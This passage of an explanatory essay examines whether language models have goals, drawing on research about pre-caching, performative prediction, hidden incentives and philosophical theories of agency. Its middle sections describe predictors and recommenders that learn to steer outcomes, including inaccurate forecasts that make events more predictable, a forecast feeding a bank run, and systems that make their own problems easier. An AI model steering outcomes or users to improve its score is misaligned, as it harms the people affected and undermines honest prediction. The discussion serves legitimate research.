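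Later tokens do affect, in one way, what a model learns to do at earlier positions. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, computes intermediate results at each position, and later positions can use those results through a mechanism called attention. The training procedure adds up the loss over all positions, so it also adjusts the computation at position 10 to reduce the loss at position 50. That computation can make token 50 easier to predict, although the model's prediction at position 10 can't change what token 50 is.

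In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) test two explanations for why a model's intermediate results contain information about later tokens. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes things that are no use for the next token, because they will help with later ones. Under *breadcrumbs*, it computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help later too. To tell these apart, they trained myopic models, which can still read their earlier results but whose training never adjusts an earlier computation to improve a later prediction. If a myopic model does much worse than a normal one, the normal one must have been pre-caching.

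They first built an artificial task in which it helps to compute values before they are needed. At each position the model received a random number and a switch. If the switch was off, the correct output was the number itself. If it was on, the correct output was the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers x. A small network can compute one sine at each position and save it, but it can't easily compute ten at once. With the switch always on, the normal model's loss was 0.0074 and the myopic model's was 1.26, which is what a model would get by always answering zero. With the switch on only 1% of the time, the losses were 0.096 and 1.10. The normal model still computed the sines in advance, even though each had less than a 10% chance of ever being needed at that rate.

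The result was very different for ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million short passages.

| Model | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Focused on the next token, reading a normal model's earlier results | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the normal model's loss by 2.05 nats and the myopic model's by 1.93, or about 94% as much. So breadcrumbs explain most of what GPT-2 gains from its earlier computations. The third row measures how much preparing for later tokens hurts prediction of the next one. There, a separate network does all the preparing, so the model can be used entirely for predicting the next token, yet its loss is only 0.02 nats lower than with normal training. GPT-2 seems to lose very little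 accuracy on the next token by preparing for later ones.

Larger models may prepare more for later tokens. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Pythia family of open models and found that the gap between normal and myopic training widened with size, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But they started from Pythia models that had already been pretrained normally, so part of the gap could reflect how well each model adjusted to a new kind of training. The largest model they tested is also small by 2026 standards.

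How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared small models on two artificial tasks. On sequences generated by a grammar, the computation before the first output token contained information mainly about the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, it contained comparatively large amounts of information about later tokens, including in models trained only on next-token loss. We would expect this if the loss encourages preparation only where it helps, because a wrong first step on a path can't be fixed later, while most grammatical constraints are local.

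Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found another reason why a model might compute something it doesn't need yet. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a calculation helps at position 30, the model may also do it at position 10. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing, and they worked out how to divide each training update into a part that serves the next token directly, a part due to pre-caching and a part due to sharing.

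They applied the method to a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so the model could ignore them for now. It represented them anyway, though less well than the squares that mattered. The influence of the direct part on these squares was indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval -4.69 to 2.74). Pre-caching had a small positive influence (0.55 to 3.05), and sharing had a larger one (2.93 to 9.91). At least in this model, much of what looks like foresight is a side effect of reusing the same weights. Finding information about later tokens inside a model therefore doesn't by itself show that training rewarded looking ahead.

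None of this preparation amounts to steering. A forecaster who draws a pressure chart on Monday because she will need it on Thursday is preparing, but she doesn't influence Thursday's weather and needs no preference about it. The distinction is less clear when a base model generates text, because what it prepared for a later token can help determine that token. Researchers have found such planning inside post-trained models. But pretraining never involved comparing two texts that a base model might have written and favouring the one that was easier to continue.

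### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

Prediction can become a goal about the world only if the prediction affects the outcome and training gives the predictor credit for that effect. The first condition does not guarantee the second.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability $p$ that a festival will sell out. People rush to buy tickets when the figure is high and don't bother when it is low, so the festival actually sells out with probability

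$$f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

The newspaper trains its forecasting model with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that this score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss used for language models. When a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, the forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting what she believes.

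One way to train the model is to publish a forecast for many similar festivals, count how many sell out, and retrain on the results. If the first forecast is 0.9, 82% of the festivals sell out, so the retrained model forecasts 0.82. Then 75.6% sell out, and the next model forecasts 0.756. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance from 0.5, so the forecast is about 0.54 after ten rounds. It converges to 0.5, where it equals the actual probability and the expected score is -0.693.

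The other way is to choose the forecast for the score it will bring, including its effect on ticket sales.

| Forecast | Actual probability of selling out | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | -0.681 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | -0.584 |
| 0.96 | 0.868 | -0.460 |
| 0.99 | 0.892 | -0.506 |

The best-scoring forecast is about 0.96 or, since the example is symmetrical, about 0.04. Either one makes the outcome more certain and so easier to predict. Neither is accurate, since 0.96 overstates the real probability by about nine percentage points. The accurate forecast of 0.5 scores worse than every other forecast between 0.01 and 0.99.

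The two procedures use the same score on the same festivals, and the difference between them is a single term in the derivative of the expected score $S$:

$$\frac{dS}{dp} = \underbrace{\frac{f(p)}{p} - \frac{1-f(p)}{1-p}}_{\text{accuracy}} + \underbrace{f'(p)\,\bigl[\ln p - \ln(1-p)\bigr]}_{\text{influence}}$$

Retraining on past results uses only the accuracy term, because it treats the observed outcomes as fixed. At a forecast of 0.6 this term is -0.083, so retraining moves the forecast down towards 0.5. The influence term there is +0.324, so a procedure that includes both terms moves the forecast up. Such a procedure favours forecasts that make the festival's outcome more certain, which is a preference about the world. Retraining on past results doesn't favour any particular effect on ticket sales, even though the forecast still affects them.

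Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed the general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a customer has a high risk of default, so it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from using it, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data that result from its own use. In the festival example, 0.5 is stable, and 0.96 and 0.04 are optimal.

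Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well enough behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Under somewhat different conditions, they show that stable and optimal models lie close together. The festival example fails one of those conditions, because the slope of the logarithmic score grows without limit near 0 and 1, so its stable and optimal models are far apart. Perdomo and colleagues add that any case of performative prediction can be recast as a reinforcement learning problem. In these cases, Patel's comparison is much more than a change of vocabulary, because the predictor's output has consequences that a reward could depend on.

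A stable forecast can still do great harm. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under their formula for the readers' response, the accurate forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Applying repeated retraining to this formula moves a first forecast slightly below 0.6 down to 0.1, and one slightly above 0.6 up to 0.9. In the second case the system has helped to bring about a probable bank run, and its forecast is perfectly accurate. It reached 0.9 because its first forecast was above 0.6, not because a run improved its score, since 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected logarithmic score.

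Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a predictor is steering. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that actively shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. To detect steering, one has to know how the system was selected or trained, or see what it does when steering and accuracy conflict.

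A developer also can't reliably remove the incentive by choosing a different score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no question, some scoring rule makes the highest-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired, provided the forecast's effect on the outcome is limited. No rule can guarantee this with three or more possible outcomes, and a language model's next token has tens of thousands. They suggest, more practically, leaving the term for the forecast's influence on the outcome out of training, as repeated retraining does.

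### Can training reveal a hidden incentive?

Leaving out the influence term is harder than it sounds, because seemingly unrelated parts of the training process can reintroduce it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how this happens. It calls an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, revealed if the training method would lead the system to learn that behaviour given unlimited capacity and experience, and hidden if it would not. In the festival example the incentive to forecast 0.96 is present whichever method the newspaper uses, but repeated retraining hides it.

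The simplest test was to predict two random quantities that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. If the system predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying at the next step and became trivial to predict. A system could therefore accept a worse score now to make the problem easier later. Systems trained with ordinary gradient descent, the method used in pretraining, almost never did this.

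Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The loss function stayed the same, yet the systems often learned to make the bad prediction, especially in large populations. Gradient descent only adjusted each copy to its current problem. But the selection step compared the copies' performance after a while, so it favoured copies that had made their own problems easier.

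Such an incentive can also be revealed without selection. In a second test, a system could defect or cooperate, and cooperating reduced its immediate reward but increased its reward at the next step. The researchers set it to maximise only the immediate reward, so it should always have defected. In three of five runs, a system using Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. The system usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to cooperate just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. Q-learning wrongly credited those higher rewards to the current choice to cooperate.

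The researchers also simulated a news recommender that predicted which articles users would click, in a world where seeing an article changed users' interests and how often they came back. Adding population-based training made the recommender more accurate and also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. A countermeasure that moved the systems between copies of the environment had worked well in the simple tests but didn't work well here.

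These experiments establish that changing the training method can turn a predictor into something that steers, even if its stated objective stays the same. But they used very small systems, none of them language models, and a simulation the researchers had designed to allow steering. The theoretical papers don't test whether training makes language models steer either. The experiments and papers therefore provide no evidence that pretraining has ever produced a language model that steers its data, but they don't rule it out.

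If the training text is fixed in advance, the incentive to make text more predictable is absent during pretraining, because the model's outputs can't change the text. It appears across generations when developers train new models on text that older ones wrote, as OpenAI does. An older model that wrote very predictable text would lower its successor's loss. The older model's own training gave it no credit for this, so the incentive would normally stay hidden, much as it does when the newspaper retrains on last year's festivals.

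Selecting among training runs could reveal an incentive for models to influence their users or their future training data. Developers compare many runs and keep the ones that do best. If they compared the models after this influence had occurred, and kept the one with the lowest prediction loss, they would be doing by hand what population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' tests. Comparing models on a fixed set of texts that no model has influenced would not reveal the incentive.

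## Is having a goal a fact about the system or about the observer?

A thermostat set to 20°C switches the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. People naturally say it is trying to keep the room at 20°C, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought there could be good reason to talk this way. He used the term "intentional stance" for explaining a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. In his view, roughly, it makes sense to treat a system as having a goal when doing so helps us understand what it does.

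Dennett also described two other stances, which *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts the thermostat's behaviour from its material, a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes an electrical contact. One who takes the design stance ignores the strip and relies on what the manufacturer built the device to do. One who takes the intentional stance says that the thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. All three observers predict that the heating will come on, but attributing beliefs and desires to a thermostat adds almost nothing to knowing its design.

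Attributing a goal helps much more with predicting a chess program. Hardly anyone could work out the program's next move from its circuits or code. But an opponent who assumes the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen can predict that it will probably save the queen. It isn't obvious whether the opponent has discovered something about the program or only found a convenient way to describe it.

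### Sutton's earlier view

Sutton drew on Dennett to answer this question in a short essay from July 2016, which he revised and republished in 2020. He started from McCarthy's definition of intelligence and asked how anyone can know whether something has a goal. According to Matuschak's reading notes, *Rich Sutton*, he answered that having a goal depends on the relationship between the system and an observer, not on the system alone.

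His example was also a thermostat. A resident understands it best as something that keeps the house at a certain temperature, because she can then predict that the heating will come on if she opens a window and go off if she lights a fire. A technician who has come to repair the thermostat learns little from that description, because it no longer keeps the house at any temperature. He needs to know about the strip and the contact. The 2020 version, in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, defines a goal-achieving system as one "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms", according to mkschleg's notes.

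In these notes, mkschleg adds that the technician's view removes the "mirage" of having goals, but this doesn't follow from the definition. The resident's predictions come true, so she is not under an illusion, and the technician would make the same predictions if he lived in the house.

Sutton's 2025 denial that language models have substantive goals is hard to reconcile with this, because it sounds like a claim about the models themselves, regardless of who observes them. His later requirement that an agent be able to tell how well it is doing also concerns the agent itself, and no observer can meet it on the agent's behalf.

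He may have changed his mind, but he still cites the definition the essay set out to explain. He also told Patel that you can't *attribute* a goal to a system that just sits there predicting, which is close to the essay's language. The reading that best reconciles his statements is that in 2025 he was applying the test of outcomes and mechanisms to a pretrained model, and the model failed it.

Suppose we give AlphaZero a chess position that two beginners reached after twenty clumsy moves, and give a base model the written record of the same game. Knowing that AlphaZero plays to win is enough to predict that it will play a strong move. If the base model also had the goal of winning, it should play as well as it can. But pretraining favours matching the text, and the record of a game between beginners usually continues with another weak move. An observer should therefore predict the base model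 better by asking what such a record would contain next than by asking which move wins.

This reading makes sense of Sutton's denial, but it turns the denial into a comparison between two kinds of explanation, which can come out differently for another model or another observer. Someone using a coding agent usually predicts it best by assuming that it will get the program to work. Sutton would then have to say that, relative to this user, the agent has a goal, even if its weights never change. Learning from surprise could help explain why some systems pursue outcomes more reliably than others, but having a goal would no longer require it.

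The reconciliation also uses Dennett's design stance, which Sutton's contrast between outcomes and mechanisms leaves out. Nobody predicts a base model's output by calculating with its billions of weights. The observer of the chess game instead used the fact that developers trained the model to continue text. For a base model, the design stance is often the most useful of Dennett's three stances.

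### Four conditions of agency

Abel and colleagues defend a similar view in reinforcement learning. They define agency roughly as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Their four conditions for agency come largely from a 2009 account by Barandiaran and others: the system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer can't check any of these conditions without first making a choice that the system doesn't determine. They call a full set of such choices a reference frame.

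The boundary between agent and environment is the easiest case. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, if a learning program contains a neural network, an engineer could count the whole network and its random number generator as the agent, or count only the last few layers and treat everything else as environment. Jiang showed in 2019 that even the optimal policy can depend on this choice.

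A system is the source of its actions only if it starts some of them itself. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. To say where an action started, though, an observer has to decide which causes to consider. Kenton and others, who developed a method for finding agents in causal models, acknowledge that it can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another.

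Abel and colleagues cite an earlier proof that whether any policy is adaptive depends on the class of changes an observer has in mind. For example, a policy that always brakes at a red light and always drives at a green one adapts in the sense that its output changes with its input, but the rule it follows never changes. Sutton's complaint about frozen weights and Patel's reply about learning in context show a similar disagreement over which changes count.

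### Why behaviour alone never fixes a goal

The remaining condition, having a goal, is the most problematic, because an observer can describe any system with outputs as pursuing one. An observer can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of doing so. They can also say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill or, in an example from Abel and colleagues, of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

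A result from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, makes the problem exact. An agent's behaviour is optimal for a reward if no other policy would earn more. If the reward is zero everywhere, the expected total is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \cdot 0\right] = 0$$

for every policy $\pi$. All policies earn the same, so all of them are optimal, and a reward of zero fits any behaviour whatsoever.

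A reward of zero for every action can even fit an agent's behaviour better than the obvious reward does. Suppose the agent with two buttons presses the left one nine times in ten. If only the left button gives a reward, this behaviour is not optimal, because the agent would earn more by always pressing left. But if both buttons give zero, it is optimal, because no other behaviour would earn more.

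To rule out the empty answer, researchers add an assumption about how agents choose. The now standard one, according to Abel and colleagues, is maximum entropy. In this simple case it means that the agent favours actions with higher rewards but is otherwise as random as possible, so that the probability of an action $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{\sum_b e^{r(b)}}$$

where $r(a)$ is its reward and the sum runs over all the actions available. A reward of zero for both buttons now predicts that the agent presses each half the time, which is wrong. To get nine presses of the left button for each press of the right one, the left button must be worth more by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The answer is no longer empty, but the assumption did much of the work. Even then, the behaviour only fixes the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 2.2 and 0 fit exactly as well as rewards of 5.2 and 3.

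This method immediately gives a reward for a language model, but that isn't enough to show that the model has a goal. A language model turns its score for each token into a probability with the same formula, so an observer can call the scores rewards, and the model's choice of each token then fits perfectly. An untrained network that produces gibberish also fits, because it uses the same formula. The supposed rewards only repeat the probabilities under another name and don't show that either network tends to bring anything about.

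An experimenter can learn more by intervening on the system. If the experimenter adds a reward of 1 for the right button, an agent that was indifferent should switch to it, while an agent for which the left button was worth 2.2 more should still prefer the left. But the experimenter has to assume that the added reward matters to the agent. Abel and colleagues conclude that some further principle must separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and they mention Dennett's principle of asking how useful it is to describe the system as having a goal.

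### A base model, alone and in a chat program

The conditions give different results for a base model on its own and for the same model running in a chat program, even though the program doesn't change the model's weights. The program only picks tokens, stores the conversation and shows replies to a user.

| Condition | What the observer must choose | Base model alone | Same model in a chat program |
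|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Which parts belong to the system | The network, which outputs a list of probabilities | The network and the software around it, which output messages |
| Source of action | Which causes to consider | Doubtful: the network doesn't pick a token | Better: the program picks each token and continues from it, though a user starts the exchange |
| Goal | What makes a goal meaningful | Continuing text accurately, which isn't an effect on the world | Perhaps answering the user, if that predicts its replies well |
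| Adaptivity | Which changes count | Yes if a new output for a new text counts; no if the weights must change | The same, but a user's correction also stays in the text and affects later replies |

Most of the difference comes from where the observer draws the system's boundary. The network alone only outputs a list of probabilities, which is hardly an action. If the observer counts the software as part of the system, the system sends messages that can affect a person.

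A chat program gives a base model a way to act, but no outcome that it clearly acts to bring about. Conversation transcripts contain both sides, so a base model may finish its reply and then write the user's next message unless the software stops it. An observer could predict this by expecting the model to continue the dialogue, but not by expecting it to help the user. Post-training can give the model a clearer goal, because it makes helpful answers more likely.

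Abel and colleagues go too far in calling the choices behind a reference frame arbitrary. They give good reasons to think that an observer must choose, and that different choices sometimes lead to different verdicts. That doesn't make all the choices equally good, and they suggest selecting frames by how well the frames predict or explain. In physics, a train's speed depends on the reference frame, but exact rules convert speeds between frames. Abel and colleagues don't yet have such rules for agency. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave the mathematics to later work.

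Abel and colleagues' argument also applies to people, who have no uniquely correct boundary either, so it can't show that language models in particular lack goals. It does show that an unqualified yes or no is incomplete. Abel and colleagues leave open whether intelligence requires agency.

### If the explanation works, is the goal real?

According to interpretationism, a system really has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge such an explanation by its accuracy, power and tractability. It is powerful if it makes predictions in many circumstances that one can specify independently, and tractable if the predictions are easy to work out.

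These criteria exclude the claim that a rock wants to roll. Lederman and Mahowald make the same argument about a falling apple. The apple's supposed desire to fall is easy to state, but an observer can tell when the apple has it only by seeing it fall. Gravity takes slightly more effort to apply and predicts far more. When a person buys coffee, however, her desire for it also predicts that she will stop after a few cups and may want some again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate in principle, but nobody could use it to predict when she will want coffee.

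Interpretationism seems to make goals depend less on the observer than Sutton's essay does. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, people can be wrong about whether an explanation is good. Somebody who talked to ELIZA, an early chatbot, might have been sure that it had beliefs, but a description of its stored responses is a better explanation because it also predicts ELIZA's mistakes. The person would have been wrong even if she never found this out. So an interpretationist can say that whether a system has a goal is a fact about its pattern of behaviour, which is there whether or not an observer notices it.

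Lederman and Mahowald think that interpretationists have some reason to ascribe attitudes to language models. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for facts about Lu. The model may answer that Lu is human, teaches, holds office hours and reads French. Saying that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history is much simpler than giving a full explanation in terms of weights and training data, which would be hopelessly complicated. Ascribing beliefs can help predict the model's answers even when it has said something false. If it makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, one can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

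But this comparison leaves out an easier alternative, which is to ask what a text about a French history professor would probably say. That predicts the answers about office hours and French just as quickly. The design stance is therefore as tractable here as the intentional stance, and in the chess example it was more accurate. The example also mainly supports attributing beliefs to the model. To get from a belief about Lu to a true answer, the observer must assume that the model wants to answer truthfully. That assumption may be safe for a post-trained assistant, but for a base model it depends on the text, which might be a novel in which a liar describes Lu.

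Lederman and Mahowald make another argument that bears more directly on intentions. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name apparently refers to Robespierre, though no earlier text had used it for him. On a standard theory of names, introducing a new name requires an intention to refer to someone with it.

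Lederman and Mahowald don't think the user's intention explains why the name refers to Robespierre. If a program fed random prompts to the model and happened to produce the same request, they think the name would still refer to him, though no user intended anything. They also don't think the name refers to him just because readers can make sense of it. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the next day's weather from it, but the frog would not be speaking English.

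They claim only that the case provides some evidence of attitudes, and one can avoid the conclusion by denying that the name refers to anyone. Even if they are right, the intention is small and need not outlast the conversation. It also doesn't obviously depend on rewards, because they conjecture that models without preference training could do the task well enough.

Under interpretationism, simple creatures such as spiders and fish easily count as having beliefs and desires, and Lederman and Mahowald accept this result. A thermostat is a borderline case, because ascribing a desire to it is accurate and easy but predicts only one kind of behaviour. Philosophers have raised a harder case, a machine with an impossibly large table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. Unlike ELIZA, it would make no mistakes that gave it away, and nobody could search the table by hand, so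 ascribing beliefs and desires to the machine would be by far the easiest way to predict its replies. Interpretationists therefore seem bound to say that it has them. Anyone who finds that absurd must think that having beliefs and desires depends partly on what goes on inside a system.

### What the system represents and how it acts

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) propose that a system needs internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act in order to have beliefs and desires. To count as a representation, an internal state must, depending on the theory, carry information about the world, help cause the system's behaviour, take part in sensible reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, or result from something like natural selection. They argue that language models do well on all of these criteria.

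Their main example is Othello-GPT, which, like the Othello network in Rofin and colleagues' experiments, learned only from lists of moves. Li and others built it and trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to use the network's internal results to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. But a probe could compute the board on its own from traces of the moves, so researchers also need to change the internal results directly. If they change the part that seems to represent a black square so that it represents a white one, and the network's moves change to match the altered board, then the network was using that information.

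Representations alone don't give a system a goal. Othello-GPT keeps track of the board and mostly outputs legal moves, but this isn't evidence that it is trying to win. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore also ask about dispositions to act. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who says that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

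Goldstein and Levinstein are much less confident here. Some of their evidence comes from economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the split. In experiments by Mei and others, ChatGPT's behaviour sometimes depended on which role it had played before. The version based on GPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer after it had been the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein take such behaviour to suggest that models can plan around other players. It is weak evidence of a goal, though, since a player with a fixed aim might make the same offer whichever role came first.

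Coding agents are better evidence. In the 2026 published version of the paper, Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents that break a large task into smaller ones, write code in many files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. They think an interpretationist would naturally say that such an agent has beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and a plan for doing so. But they raise three complications: the user supplies the agent's goal, each session begins without memories of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of competing influences rather than one coherent set of desires.

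If the first two complications ruled out having a goal, they would also rule out clear human cases. An employee can want to finish a report because her manager asked for it. A person with severe amnesia can want a glass of water, even if he won't remember wanting it tomorrow. The patchwork is a more serious problem, because if pretraining, later training, the operator's instructions and the user's request each push the agent in a different direction, there may be no single outcome that explains what it does.

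Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because a slight rewording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal. They suggest two possible replies. The first is that each session might be a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. This fits assigned goals well, but it abandons the search for a goal that belongs to the model across sessions. The second is that the model might have one hidden goal, such as pleasing the user, and only seem to change goals because what it says differs from what it believes. But an observer who may call any awkward output a lie can make almost any goal fit, so this reply is testable only if it predicts in advance which answers will change and how.

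They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have the action dispositions that desires require. The test excludes the rock, which represents nothing. It also gives a reason to exclude the giant table, if all the table does is match one string of text to another. The thermostat is a less clear case, because its metal strip carries information about the temperature, controls the heating and is there for that purpose. Whether it passes depends on how rich the representations and how varied the actions must be, and the test doesn't set a minimum.

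### Denials that the intentions are real

Other philosophers think that language models don't really have the intentions that matter, however useful it is to describe them as having intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) begins with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". When a person says this, whether she means the animal or the sports equipment depends on what she intended, even if she is wrong about what is in the window. She doesn't have to decide consciously, because her intention can be implicit and consist in the fact that a thought about the animal explains her words.

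They argue that nothing in a language model plays this part. Software turns text into numbered tokens, and "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can also process protein sequences, and nothing in the network indicates that its numbers stand for words. They also say that training is entirely about predicting tokens, so if language models have implicit intentions at all, "they intend to predict the masked token in a sequence of tokens".

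The argument from token numbers is weak because the numbers are only the input. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network updates its results for a word using the words before it, so the later results for "bat" can differ between a text about caves and a text about cricket. The claim about training is accurate for pretraining and fine-tuning on examples, but not for training with verifiable rewards, where a program that passes its tests counts as a success whether or not it matches any existing text.

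Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument against Lederman and Mahowald. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and word statistics as English, but whose words have completely different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would have the same weights and outputs as a model trained on English, so the weights alone can't determine what the words are about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people give a model's output an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, much as they might read a sentence in an ant's trail.

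This is a real difficulty for goals expressed only in words. If a model writes that it wants to protect bats, its weights don't determine which bats it means. The argument is weaker when a model uses tools. An agent that repairs a program has the same effect on the computer whatever the surrounding community means by "repair". We can identify its goal from the changes it makes and how it responds to obstacles. A system can also have a goal without intending to communicate anything, as a squirrel does when it looks for nuts.

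Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, objects to the intentional stance itself. He distinguishes intrinsic intentionality, in which a state is about something for the system that has it, from derived intentionality, which comes from people's interpretation. Someone who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought that means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Its reading is about temperature only because people use it that way. He argues that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help predict what it does, but doesn't make those beliefs meaningful for the system.

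Keshet concludes that language models aren't morally responsible for what they do. He thinks responsibility requires an agent that can take its actions as its own and commit itself to them, and that picking tokens at random from a list of probabilities doesn't meet this requirement. He is right that picking at random isn't choosing, but a system that picks at random can still have a goal. Many reinforcement learning agents pick actions at random from their policies, including the one that presses the better button nine times in ten. A user can also remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, which surely doesn't give goals to a system that had none.

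His account of training also leaves out training with verifiable rewards, which samples attempts from the model and reinforces the ones that succeed. He says that developers use sampling only after training, and he extends his argument to reasoning models. Training with verifiable rewards doesn't prove that a model acts for reasons, but a description of pretraining can't settle the question for models that have had this further training.

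Keshet's standard for responsibility would be far too strict as a test for goals, because infants and squirrels plainly want things but don't commit themselves to their actions in his sense. Intrinsic intentionality is the part of his argument that could bear on goals, but it is hard to apply without a test for when a state means something to the system itself. He denies it to language models because they manipulate symbols and lack experience of the world. Those reasons would also exclude AlphaZero, whose whole world is a board represented by numbers.

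Interpretationists will answer that having a goal is nothing more than showing a certain pattern of behaviour, and Keshet's examples don't refute them. But a theory based only on behaviour has trouble explaining why the thermometer's reading is wrong and not just unusual. The reading is wrong because people made the thermometer to show the temperature. A squirrel that buries a pebble has also made a mistake, though nobody designed the squirrel or has to interpret it. This may be because burying nuts, not pebbles, kept its ancestors alive, in which case whether a system has a goal depends partly on its history.

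## Must a goal be shaped by the consequences of acting?

An animal's own learning, as well as its ancestors' survival, can give its behaviour a purpose. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of action around this idea. He wanted to explain how reasons can affect what people do if nerves and muscles already account for every movement. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the example of raising his arm to turn on his computer. A neurophysiologist could presumably explain why the arm went up without mentioning that Ludwig wanted to write a paper.

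Dretske's solution was to distinguish what triggers a behaviour from why the system is built to respond to that trigger in that way. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses the example of a bird that pecks at things as it explores and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view, and learning connects that state to pecking. Seeing a pellet then triggers each peck, but the connection exists because the visual state occurred when red pellets were present and pecking at them brought food.

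In Butlin's summary, an output is an action, according to Dretske, if it meets three conditions:

1. Some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

The bird's visual state then counts as something like the belief that there is a red pellet in front of it, and this belief explains the peck. Dennett objected that evolution or a designer could set up the same connection. Butlin replies that without the learning condition, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. He admits that this reply isn't satisfying by itself, but mostly accepts Dretske's point.

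Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because he thought nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Machine learning makes that view hard to maintain, and it also raises problems for his three conditions.

### What learning from rewards adds

AlexNet is a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigns each category a probability for a given image and then receives the correct label, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make that label more likely. A pattern of activity inside the network comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of this correlation the network learns to answer "panda" when the pattern occurs. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions. Butlin thinks that it has a function, as a heart does, but doesn't pursue a goal, and concludes that Dretske's conditions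 are too weak.

To find what is missing, he compares AlexNet with DQN, a reinforcement learning system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels and the score. AlexNet's feedback contains the correct answer, while DQN's feedback is only the change in score. AlexNet's answers also don't affect which picture comes next, whereas DQN's moves affect what appears on the screen. DQN can therefore do well only if it learns to reach situations from which it can score.

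It does this with a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it corrects this estimate in the direction of the error

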